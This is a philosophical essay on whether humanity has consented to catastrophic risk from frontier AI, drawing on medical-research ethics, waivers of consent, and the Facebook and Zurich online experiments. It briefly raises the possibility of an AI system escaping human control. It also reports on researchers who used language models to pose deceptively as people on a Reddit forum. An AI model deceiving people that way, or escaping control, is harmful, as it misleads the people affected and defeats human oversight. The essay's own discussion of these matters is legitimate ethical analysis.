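# Consent to catastrophic technological risk by those who would bear it

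## What consent does, and the risk at issue

Consent is an act by which a person permits another to do what would otherwise wrong them. Surgeons ask for it before they operate, researchers ask for it before an experiment, and political philosophers have long looked to it as the source of a government's right to rule. Some technologies raise the question of consent on a far larger scale because they carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of human extinction or of irreversible harm to most of humanity. Those who would bear this risk include people who have never heard of the technology, small children, and people not yet born. Advanced artificial intelligence now draws the most attention of these technologies.

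The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* by imagining you in the back of a taxi with your two closest family members when a canal bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You say no. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 had to decide whether to release the model GPT-5, and lists three differences. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case. The stakes are larger, with much more than five minutes to gain and eight billion lives to lose instead of four. The taxi driver asked the passengers, whereas Altman had asked few or perhaps none of the people whose lives the release might endanger.

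Häggström thinks all three differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. The second is debatable, since the benefits grow along with the stakes. The third is about consent, which the taxi case partly obscures because the risk of the jump so clearly outweighs the benefit that anyone would refuse. Suppose instead that one passenger is bleeding badly and arriving five minutes sooner might save her. The jump may then be sensible, but the driver still has to ask the passengers, because their lives are not the driver's to risk. If they all agree, the driver does not wrong them by trying, even if the car ends up in the canal, but their consent does not cover the crew of the ship below.

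### What counts as consent

In the standard case, A's consent permits B to do something that B was not permitted to do before. Kent Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, reports near-universal agreement that consent has this power, but disputes that it does. Hurtig asks how one person's say-so could alter the reasons for and against an act, since most of them exist before anyone consents. *The Scope of Consent*, a short reference entry, offers a modest answer. People's rights give others a reason not to interfere with them, and consent removes that reason for a particular person and a particular kind of act. The other reasons remain, so a passenger's consent to a jump doesn't make the jump prudent.

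Hurtig also holds that consent is a state of mind. A paralysed patient, for example, can agree to an operation without being able to tell the surgeon. The rival view, which Hurtig takes from the philosopher John Kleinig, is that consent is a communicative act. For a risk to billions of people, the second view is more useful because a company cannot see into people's minds and needs evidence that they agreed. Nir Eyal notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* that doctors also need some outward expression of consent, which can be as little as not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe.

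Consent gives permission only if it is valid. Eyal's standard for medical consent is that it be informed, voluntary and competent. A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forms and conditions* (1998), adds that the person must intend to consent and that what they consent to must be acceptable. For example, most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave. As a working standard, valid consent to a risk that one party imposes on another requires competence, information, understanding, voluntariness, an act that expresses the consent, and a definite scope.

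Competence varies with the decision. Someone with dementia may be able to decide whether to let a neighbour in but not whether to have major surgery. People need only the information that matters to the choice, since nobody can know everything about an act. Lies and concealment invalidate consent, but Eyal reports the usual view that ignorance due purely to the early state of the science does not. So people may still be able to consent to a new technology when nobody knows how dangerous it is, provided they learn that nobody knows. Understanding is a separate condition because people often fail to take in what they hear. Philosophers disagree about whether a fair opportunity to understand is enough.

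Consent is not voluntary if it is coerced, which roughly means obtained by threatening to leave a person much worse off for refusing than they are now or ought to be. Cases where there is no threat but also no decent alternative are harder. For example, a poor patient may be able to get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial, and some writers call that patient's consent involuntary. Eyal objects that the same reasoning would absurdly imply that a rich patient could not validly consent to their only cure if it had nasty side effects.

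Consent is limited in scope, so agreeing to surgery on the ear does not permit surgery on the foot. Even broad permission can have limits. People who give tissue to a biobank, a store of samples for research, can permit studies that nobody has yet designed without permitting the sale of their data. Scope also determines whose risk a person may accept. A can lift only the duties that others owe to A, so the passenger on the left cannot accept the jump for the passenger on the right. Parents can do something like this, but only for their own children. Häggström's warning about repeated releases is, in effect, also about scope. Someone willing to accept a 2% chance of extinction from one AI model has not accepted it from every successor. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of survival would drop below one half at the thirty-fifth release.

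People often mistake preference, approval, participation or acquiescence for consent. A preference is not enough, because a passenger may badly want to arrive early without having given the driver permission to jump. Approval is not enough either, since a person can think AI development is good for the world, and tell a pollster so, without permitting any company to risk their life. As Kleinig puts it, one consents "to" a thing, which differs from agreeing "with" it. Participation means having a part in how a decision is made. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, points out that many writers on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, use "participation" and "consent" interchangeably. But a person can speak at every public hearing and still refuse consent, or give it without attending any. Acquiescence is going along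 with something by not resisting it. It amounts to consent only where a convention gives silence that meaning and the person had a real chance to object.

### Two jobs and five forms

Wong distinguishes two roles consent might have. It can justify a risk to the person who bears it, as a patient's agreement justifies surgery. It can also make a decision legitimate, meaning that those subject to the decision have reason to accept it as binding. Wong concentrates on legitimacy and does not claim that consent alone is enough to establish it.

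A decision to impose a risk can be legitimate without being justified to each person who bears it. A parliament may have every right to order a dam, and the state may still owe the families living below it a justification addressed to them. Häggström in effect gives up on consent as a justification to each person but keeps it as a source of legitimacy. Medical consent fits large engineering projects badly, in Häggström's view, because a veto for every person would prohibit nearly all of them, and anything less leaves some people exposed without their agreement. Häggström still holds that AI companies need democratically legitimate collective consent, which would take elections centred on AI risk and an electorate that understands it. In August 2025 Häggström saw neither. If such an election took place and 60% voted to go ahead, the decision might well be legitimate, but the other 40%, and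 everyone too young to vote, could still ask what justifies the risk to them.

One of the three models of consent Wong examines is explicit consent, in which people directly say yes. It has the clearest force but is the hardest to get, since nobody can ask everyone on Earth, let alone people who do not exist yet.

Implied consent, which other writers call tacit consent, is also actual consent, but people give it through conduct or silence. Wong describes a broad version that infers agreement to one risk from behaviour towards another of similar size, so that people who put up with the dangers of driving might count as having accepted a new technology. Wong doubts this inference, which needs a common measure of risk and assumes that people's values are the same across domains. Simmons's definition would exclude it, because conduct or silence counts as consent only where the person faces a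 clear choice, free of coercion, and getting into a car is not a choice about the new technology.

Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under stated conditions but have not actually given. Simmons distinguishes three versions: what fully rational people would accept, what real people would have accepted if pressed, and what a real person would have accepted if able to answer. Only the last, which covers a doctor treating an unconscious accident victim, seems to Simmons a genuine appeal to consent. The others show at most that an arrangement is good or acceptable.

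Two further forms of consent matter when a risk falls on everybody. Proxy consent is permission that one person gives on behalf of another who cannot decide, as a parent does for a small child. Collective consent is permission that a group gives through its own decision procedure, and it binds members who disagree. Wong mentions collective consent only in passing and says its justification remains controversial. Simmons gives one reason for the controversy, which is that a majority's authority over a dissenter seems to depend on the dissenter having earlier agreed to be governed by majority.

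Wong cautions those who insist on explicit consent that choosing a model of consent is partly choosing a political ideal. The caution draws on the anthropologist Steve Rayner, who suggested that explicit consent suits direct democracy, implied consent suits markets and hypothetical consent suits hierarchies. This is a fair point about legitimacy, but it has less force when the question is whether a particular person has agreed to a risk of death, since that hardly depends on the political ideals of those around her.

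### What the developers believe

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (30 May 2023) announced a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff express more fear in private than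 to the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10% and saying the company did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. Critics think the danger is exaggerated. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story on the public, and others suspect the warnings are a sales pitch.

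The statements are good evidence of what people inside these companies believe and weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate for AI as a whole, not for one company or model. But the belief matters even if the estimate is wrong. A driver who thinks the jump has a one in ten chance of killing the passengers must ask them first. A probability far below 10% could matter too. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but grants that decision theorists dispute what such calculations prove when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous.

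### The argument

The case against the developers has four premises.

1. Exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent wrongs them, unless something else justifies it.
2. The development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, exposes everyone to such a risk.
3. The people exposed have not consented in any form that counts.
4. Nothing else justifies exposing them.

If all four are true, frontier developers wrong the people they put at risk, and they do so even if the catastrophe never comes.

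Many philosophers accept something like premise 1, as Martin Smith notes in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*. He adds that attempts to spell out the right run into notorious puzzles. The main one is that almost everything people do puts others at some risk. A strict right against all such risk would forbid driving a car in any town where someone else lives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes in its entry on risk. It is also hard to set a probability below which the right lapses because, as Robert Nozick noted, the tradition that takes rights seriously counts even the theft of a penny as a violation. The Stanford entry settles on a right that other considerations can override, and calls the problem of saying when they do so the "exemption problem". Premise 1 allows for such exceptions with its "unless", and the word "serious" excludes trivial cases.

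The exemption problem then returns in premise 4. Part of the entry's solution is that A may expose B to the risks of A's driving because B may do the same to A, within a fair system that works to the advantage of both. Frontier AI fits this poorly because most people impose no comparable risk on the developers in return, so a defence has to appeal to the benefits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, in the hope that AI would save humanity from other dangers. That trade-off may be reasonable, but whether Aaronson or anyone else may accept it for the rest of humanity is again a question about consent.

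Premise 2 depends on the facts about AI. If Ball is right, the premise is false and the argument fails. Company heads who signed the 2023 statement cannot easily make this objection.

The discussion below is mainly about premise 3, and covers premises 1 and 4 where consent bears on them. According to premise 3, none of the five forms of consent is enough. But a defender of the developers could rely on different forms for different people. Adults might consent by vote or through what they buy and use, parents might consent for their children, and people not yet born might be covered by what they would reasonably accept. Each form would have to work for the people it is meant to cover.

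## Informed consent in medicine and research, and when it may be waived

Medicine has the most detailed consent rules of any field, including rules for proceeding without it. These exceptions matter for AI because nobody can ask eight billion people for permission. A defender of AI developers may prefer to argue that asking isn't always necessary, and medicine offers the best precedents for that argument.

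### Why a patient can overrule a doctor

Informed consent gives one person with no medical training a veto over any number of experts. Plato thought that the sick should go to a physician and that people who need governing should go to someone able to govern. Eyal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that defenders of democracy can answer Plato's point about government, because a large crowd of voters may judge better than an expert. The veto needs a different defence because a patient decides alone.

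One defence of informed consent is that it protects patients and research subjects. Patients usually care more about their own health than their doctors do, and researchers have careers to advance. But protection can't explain why doctors must respect the refusal of a Jehovah's Witness who will die without a blood transfusion. Autonomy, meaning that people govern their own lives by their own values, explains that case better but doesn't explain every case as well. Eyal compares two doctors who examine a man without asking. One checks his testicles for cancer, and the other studies a mole on his cheek from across the desk. Neither examination interferes much with the man's plans, yet only the first is a serious wrong, which suggests that control over one's body matters in its own right.

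Other writers defend consent because it protects people from assault, deceit and exploitation, or because it maintains public trust in medicine. A problem with the trust argument is that a doctor who was certain of never being found out would have less reason to ask for consent.

Bodily control lends little support to a veto over AI, because AI companies don't touch anyone's body. Autonomy is a stronger basis for one, because whether to accept a chance of death in return for possible cures or wealth is partly a question of values, and engineers have no special expertise in other people's values. Eyal also describes an argument, which bioethicists rarely use, that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control and that a right to refuse helps prevent this. That argument applies rather well to a handful of companies making decisions for everybody.

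Public health measures, however, go ahead with little individual consent, even when they affect people's bodies more than ordinary treatment does. A health authority that adds fluoride to the water supply acts under a public mandate and for the health of the population it exposes, whereas a company releasing an AI model also has its own revenue to consider. This difference weakens any claim by a developer that releasing a model is more like fluoridation than like surgery. According to Eyal, the need for robust consent grows with the risk, the controversy over the values at stake, and the practitioner's conflicts of interest and lack of supervision.

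### Nuremberg, Helsinki and Belmont

In 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its judgment included ten conditions for experiments on people, which became *The Nuremberg Code*. The first begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." The subject must have the legal capacity to consent, must be free of force, fraud and constraint, and must understand the experiment's purpose, methods and hazards. Everyone who starts or directs the experiment has a personal duty to check the quality of that consent, which they cannot delegate with impunity.

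The other conditions apply even to willing subjects. Point 5 rules out any experiment where there is prior reason to believe that death or disabling injury will occur, "except, perhaps," where the physicians also serve as subjects. Point 6 limits the risk to what the humanitarian importance of the problem warrants. Point 9 lets subjects end the experiment if they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to them. Point 10 requires the scientist in charge to be prepared to stop at any stage if there is probable cause to believe that continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject.

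Point 5's exception for experimenters who are also subjects does little to help AI developers, even though they would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else. They may not need the exception, since a 10% chance of disaster is hardly reason to believe that disaster *will* occur, and the exception doesn't remove the requirement of consent anyway. Häggström's taxi driver shares the passengers' risk, which is some evidence that the driver believes the odds are good, but it doesn't mean the passengers have agreed to take that risk.

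Point 10 is more of a problem. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) people have already downloaded. It also could not switch off a system that had escaped human control.

Judges wrote the Nuremberg Code for a criminal trial, and doctors later wrote their own code, the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last revised in 2024). The declaration is more flexible than the Nuremberg Code about people who cannot consent, but equally strict about protecting them. It says that the search for knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants, and that researchers must uphold its principles even in a public health emergency. Researchers also remain responsible for protecting participants who have consented. People who cannot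 consent may take part only if the research is likely to benefit them personally or carries only minimal risk and burden. American law makes much the same two exceptions.

That law grew out of the Tuskegee scandal. For four decades the US Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, and it kept effective treatment from them so as not to interrupt the study. Congress set up a national commission in 1974, whose *Belmont Report* (1979) based consent on respect for persons and divided it into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The report says that research volunteers might want to know considerably more than patients do, since they may take a risk for no personal gain. It also asks review committees to be "extraordinarily insistent" on the justification for research that could seriously impair people. The justification would usually be a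 likely benefit to the subject or, in rare cases, the subject's obvious willingness.

### The minimal-risk waiver

The American rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule because many federal agencies share them, start from a requirement to get informed consent first. An institutional review board, the committee that must approve a study, can waive this requirement. Under section 46.116(f) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the board must find and document that five conditions hold:

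1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If it uses identifiable private information or biological samples, researchers could not practicably use them in a form that hides whose they are.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive further relevant information afterwards.

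AI deployment easily meets the condition on practicability for bystanders, because no company could contact everyone its model might kill. Users are different, because a company could ask each of them directly for consent before they first log in. The condition on identifiable information is about privacy and has little to do with catastrophe.

The main obstacle to waiving consent is the requirement that the risk be minimal. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a risk as minimal if the probability and magnitude of the expected harm are no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade comes to about 1% a year if spread evenly. An American's chance of dying on the roads, one of the larger dangers of ordinary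 life, is about one in 8,500 a year. On Hubinger's estimate, the AI risk to each person is about ninety times as high, and this comparison does not account for the difference between one person dying and everyone dying.

A developer could reply that a single release accounts for only part of that risk, perhaps less than a ninetieth of a year's total, and so might pass the test alone. The arithmetic is fair, but a drug company could use the same reasoning to split a dangerous trial into a hundred small ones, and a competent review board would assess the programme as a whole. A better reply is that the present model is too weak to cause a catastrophe and that the danger lies in its successors. If that is true, the release may be minimal-risk. But this argument works only while the models stay weak, and under the Common Rule the company would have to persuade a review board of it, whereas at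 present the company can make that judgment itself.

Defining minimal risk by the risks of daily life also fails when the activity being judged can change those risks. If AI companies expose everyone to a 1% annual risk of death for long enough, that risk becomes part of daily life, and the next release adds no more than an ordinary risk. The definition works for blood tests and questionnaires because that research doesn't change the risks of daily life.

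The condition on rights and welfare concerns the effects of the waiver, not those of the research. A patient in a safe comparison of two standard drugs loses little by not being asked. With AI, a waiver takes away people's chance to refuse a risk of death, and if they have a right not to face such a risk without agreeing to it, the waiver overrides that right. A company can inform people afterwards if an accident is minor, but not if it causes human extinction.

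A board can waive consent only if it finds that all the conditions hold, so the difficulty of asking people is never enough by itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug and device trials, kept the same limit on risk when it adopted a similar waiver in its *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023). The Common Rule also bars a board from waiving consent to store or reuse a person's identifiable data if researchers have asked that person for broad permission to do so and the person has refused.

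### The emergency exception and PolyHeme

A different rule allows risks far above the minimum. Someone bleeding to death after a car crash can't consent, but doctors can't improve the treatment of such patients without trials. The FDA therefore created what it called "a narrow exception" in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996). The conditions are now in section 50.24 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*.

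The subjects must be in a life-threatening situation for which the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Consent must be infeasible because their condition prevents it, treatment has to start before anyone can reach a representative, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify in advance who will need it. Taking part must offer the subjects a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal and other preclinical studies, and the risks must be reasonable given their condition and the alternatives. The trial must also be impracticable without the exception.

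Researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place, publish its plans, risks and expected benefits before it starts, and publish the results when it ends. An independent committee must monitor the data. Researchers must try to reach the subject's representative or a relative while treatment can still work, and a subject who recovers can leave the trial.

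PolyHeme, a blood substitute made from human haemoglobin, became the best-known test of this rule. Its maker, Northfield Laboratories, wanted to give it to injured patients before they reached a hospital. *Human Polymerized Hemoglobin for the Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock* (Moore, Moore and colleagues, 2009) reports on 714 patients with dangerously low blood pressure at 29 urban trauma centres. At the scene of the injury, patients received at random either PolyHeme or a salt solution, which replaces lost fluid but does not carry oxygen as blood does. This part of the trial fits the exception well, since no blood was available at the scene.

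The controversy was about treatment after patients reached the hospital. Patients in the control group could have blood as soon as they arrived, while those in the PolyHeme group stayed on PolyHeme, up to six units over the first 12 hours, before they received blood. The case for enrolling people without consent had been that no blood was available, but the median journey took 26 minutes, so for most of the 12 hours patients were in a hospital that had plenty of blood. According to the review *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, the average time to a blood transfusion was 14.1 hours in the PolyHeme group and 1.5 hours in the control group.

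In *An Open Letter to IRBs Considering Northfield Laboratories' PolyHeme Trial*, the ethicists Kipnis, King and Nelson (2006) objected to the hospital stage, where a satisfactory treatment, stored blood, was available. Senator Charles Grassley attached their letter to one of his own. Northfield replied, as Medical Device Daily reported, that stored blood "may not be the optimal treatment" early on, that the FDA took direct benefit to mean a survival benefit, and that 32 review boards had examined the protocol. Northfield was right that doctors had reasons to look for something better than stored blood. But a treatment can be satisfactory without being optimal, and a patient who was awake could have chosen the blood.

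Within 30 days, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group had died, compared with 9.6% of the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that PolyHeme caused any deaths. Among patients whose treatment followed the protocol, the figures were 11.1% and 9.3%. Adverse events were more common with PolyHeme (93% against 88%). Investigators reported heart attacks in 3% of the PolyHeme group and 1% of the control group, although a committee that did not know which treatment patients had received found no discernible difference. Moore and colleagues still judged the balance of benefit and risk favourable where patients need blood and can't get it. But another review, *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers* (2023), recounts that PolyHeme had missed its target for showing that mortality was no worse than with standard care, that the FDA refused approval in May 2009, and that Northfield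 filed for bankruptcy.

The exception worked better in a later trial. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers gave thawed plasma to some injured patients during helicopter transport. They changed nothing else about the patients' treatment, before or after arrival, so no one gave up standard treatment to be in the trial. People who lived in the area could refuse in advance by asking for a bracelet that would keep them out. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, a follow-up study with the people enrolled, reports a 9.8% lower mortality rate with plasma.

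AI developers could use a rule like this one, because it doesn't require the risk to be minimal. Advanced AI might lead to cures for diseases that will otherwise kill hundreds of millions of people now alive. Someone dying of an untreatable cancer is in much the same position as the crash victim, and might accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse.

The direct-benefit clause therefore gives some support for waiving consent, but only for people already in mortal danger. It doesn't let doctors expose the patient's neighbours to the risk. A healthy twenty-year-old has less to gain from a cure than that patient and far more years to lose, and someone too poor to afford the cure would bear the same risk of extinction as the company's shareholders. The clause also requires preclinical evidence, and there is no equivalent of an animal study for an AI far more capable than people.

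The history of PolyHeme suggests a further difficulty in applying the emergency exception to AI. The exception no longer applies once a satisfactory treatment is available, as blood was in the hospital. For AI, the comparable alternative may be slower development with more work on safety, which could bring many of the same cures later. People who will die before then have a real complaint against delay, but it has to be weighed against other people's lives. The emergency rule was never meant for such weighing, since it covers cases where the person who bears the risk also stands to benefit.

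The FDA rule's grounds for treating consent as infeasible do not apply either. Most adults exposed to AI risk are conscious, able to decide and identifiable. Asking them is difficult because there are so many of them and because companies choose to work so fast. A company may answer that its rivals set the pace. That would explain why it cannot wait, but if the companies are together creating the emergency, it is odd for them to use it as a reason not to ask. They could consult communities, publish their plans and accept independent monitoring today, but these steps alone would not satisfy the FDA's rule, which requires them in addition to its other conditions.

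### Two experiments on people who did not know

Online research has already tested the limits of these exceptions. In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week, hiding some posts with positive words from one group and some with negative words from another. Adam Kramer of Facebook and the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative ones. The effect was tiny, but the study caused considerable anger.

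The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, although nobody had told them about the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its review board had no jurisdiction because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal later published an expression of concern, noting that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent.

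From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used language models to post more than 1,700 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The forum had nearly four million members and banned undisclosed AI comments. Some of the AI accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first used the earlier posts of the person being answered to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. A draft paper reported that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones.

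The Zurich team told the forum's moderators about its experiment only afterwards, in 2025. The researchers argued that a realistic test required people not to know, and the university at first described the risks as minimal. These claims correspond to the first two conditions of the American waiver, although Swiss researchers were not subject to it. A university ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible, but its advice was not binding. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish.

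The researchers could understandably believe that the risk was small, but it is harder to see how they could know, since they had no idea who was reading and a rape survivor might have been confiding in a machine. The harm in both cases was trivial compared with a catastrophe, yet many people still thought that someone should have asked for their consent. This supports the view that consent matters for reasons other than protection from injury.

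### Whether releasing a product is research

Legally, these rules mostly don't apply to AI companies. The Common Rule covers research that a US federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge, while companies release models mainly to sell them. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information or samples, which excludes a farmer who has never used a chatbot and anyone not yet born. Even when the rules do cover a study, review boards should not count the long-range effects of applying its knowledge as risks, so a study that taught someone how to build a dangerous system could pass review if nobody was hurt in the laboratory.

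The Belmont Report says that a medical procedure is not research merely because it is new, but that radically new procedures should be formally researched at an early stage. In a footnote, it declines to make any policy on "social experimentation" and leaves the problem to a successor body.

In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Linnet Taylor describes generative AI as an experiment on whole societies, run by companies that observe users and build their products into systems people can hardly avoid. Taylor thinks regulators should now address the issue. Philosophers of technology, including Ibo van de Poel, have proposed conditions for experiments of this kind.

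The legal objection defeats any claim that AI companies are breaking the research rules, but it is much weaker against the moral argument, because medical practice also requires consent. A surgeon has to ask the patient even when the operation is treatment rather than research. A company that denies doing research can also hardly invoke the exceptions that allow research without consent. A farmer who falls outside the definition of a human subject still has not agreed to anything, and the definition means only that no review board will protect the farmer's interests.

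Michelle Meyer, an American bioethicist and lawyer, objects that people are too suspicious of experiments in the first place. *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015) describes an "A/B illusion": few people complain when a company imposes an untested practice on everyone, but they feel like guinea pigs when it gives half of them an alternative to find out which is better. Facebook's ordinary news feed was also an untested influence on users' moods. Meyer argued that the emotion study could have qualified for a waiver as minimal-risk research, and that treating such studies as scandals would lead companies to stop testing or stop publishing their results.

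Meyer and colleagues then tested the idea in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, published in 2019 as *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce catheter infections. The director could print safety steps on doctors' badges, display them on posters, or randomly assign patients to one of the two policies and compare the results. Many participants thought it was appropriate to adopt either policy for all patients but inappropriate to run the experiment comparing them. The pattern held across nine domains and was just as strong among people with more education and among relevant professionals.

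Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn disputed this in *Critical Condition*, with evidence that people dislike a corporate experiment no more than they dislike its worse option. If so, people are objecting to one of the policies rather than to the experiment. Meyer's group answered in 2020 with five more studies of 1,955 people, each of whom judged both policies as well as the experiment. People often disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies. This is good evidence that an aversion to experiments exists, though its strength probably varies with the case.

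Meyer's findings are a reason to be wary of arguing that AI deployment is wrong *because* it is an experiment. People may find that argument convincing partly because they dislike experiments, and they might give up that dislike if they thought about it. The anger at the Facebook and Zurich experiments is weaker evidence for the same reason, although the Zurich team also lied to people, which doesn't happen in Meyer's scenarios.

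Beyond that, the findings don't help the developers much. In Meyer's scenarios, both policies are acceptable and the director has the authority to choose either. The argument against the developers is that no one has the authority to impose a serious risk of death on the whole world, whether or not the risk is randomised. Meyer and colleagues also found signs that some people think a policy needs consent when it applies to half a population but not when it applies to all of it. If that reasoning is mistaken for posters in a hospital, it is also mistaken for AI, and a company still needs permission when it exposes everyone at once.

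## One person's refusal and the impossibility of opting out

In 2006 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that medical informed consent, in which a doctor asks each patient and accepts a refusal, does not transfer to populations. A company seeking permission to expose everyone to a serious risk of death therefore could not rely on this method, though it is the obvious one. Nobody can say precisely which people a large project will affect, and giving each of them a veto is unrealistic for an engineering project. Hansson's most important reason was that informed consent focuses on whether the public will accept a ready-made proposal, when the public should take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives.

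### Whom to ask, and about what

A surgeon knows which patient an operation puts at risk. The owner of a planned chemical plant can't identify everyone a leak might harm, because the owner doesn't know which way the wind will carry it or who will move into the area in ten years' time. This problem is smaller for a risk of extinction. A frontier developer knows that the risk extends to everyone alive, although it still can't list people not yet born.

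The complaint about ready-made proposals is more serious. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, points out that patients mostly accept or refuse whatever the doctor proposes, and that few mind, because they share the doctor's aim of restoring their health. Technology serves many aims, and people disagree about them. Opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, objected that the new masts served only luxury, since the old ones were good enough for ordinary phones. A yes-or-no question about the safety of one mast doesn't let them raise that objection. In the same way, someone who wants AI for medical research but not a general-purpose system more capable than people can't express that view by accepting or refusing the next model.

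Asveld concludes that decisions about technology need wider debate than medical decisions do, but that the individual should have less power to settle them. In medicine, researchers measure the risk under controlled conditions, and the patient only has to judge whether it is worth taking. With a new technology, the size of the risk is in dispute, so a refusal may rest on a mistake about the facts rather than on the person's values.

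A frightened person may misjudge the risk, which is a fair reason not to let one such estimate settle the matter for everybody. But medicine respects even mistaken refusals. Eyal's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who turns down a safe and urgent operation because of a simple misunderstanding, with no time left to correct it. Doctors still may not strap the patient to the bed and operate. Experts also disagree widely about AI, and that uncertainty weakens the developers' claim to decide as much as it weakens the public's.

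A ready-made offer can be acceptable. *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* gives the examples of air passengers and overseas volunteers, who choose whether to take part while other people decide what is on offer. Their consent is real because they can stay at home. Hansson's complaint is therefore strongest when people can neither shape the proposal nor stay out of it.

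### The arithmetic of a veto

Suppose a project needs the agreement of *n* people, and each independently refuses with probability *p*. The chance that nobody refuses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of unanimity is about 37% among 1,000 people and about 0.005% among 10,000. Among eight billion people, it is a decimal with roughly 3.5 million zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. For an even chance of worldwide unanimity, each person's probability of refusing could be no more than about one in 11.5 billion.

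Neighbours read the same news and share the same fears, so their decisions to refuse are correlated, which makes unanimity more likely. If each of a town's 10,000 people had a 0.1% chance of refusing and they all thought exactly alike, the chance that nobody refused would be 99.9%. But the expected number of refusals stays the same however people influence one another, and 0.1% of eight billion is eight million. Refusals could be more common still because a veto is worth money, and a resident with no real objection to a dam might refuse until the builders paid.

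Opponents of frontier AI may not mind if one person's refusal is enough to prohibit it, since a prohibition may be what they want. In his 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström admits that even for him a blanket prohibition would be "a bit much". The same rule would also stop dams and power lines, so anyone who wants to give each person a veto over AI has to explain why AI is different.

### When every option puts someone at risk

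A universal veto can also forbid every option at once. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a "society of stalemates" in which you can stop me driving through your town and I can stop you heating your house with coal, because the smoke is bad for my health.

In one of Hansson's cases, gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Or the manager can release the gas outside, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Hansson uses the case to argue that a rational person need not simply minimise expected deaths, which would mean sending in the repairman (0.9 expected deaths against 10). If each person can veto a risk to themselves, the case also ends in deadlock, because the repairman can refuse to go in and any one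 of the neighbours can refuse the gas, but the manager still has to do something.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that there is no safe choice about whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom therefore compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, rather than to Russian roulette.

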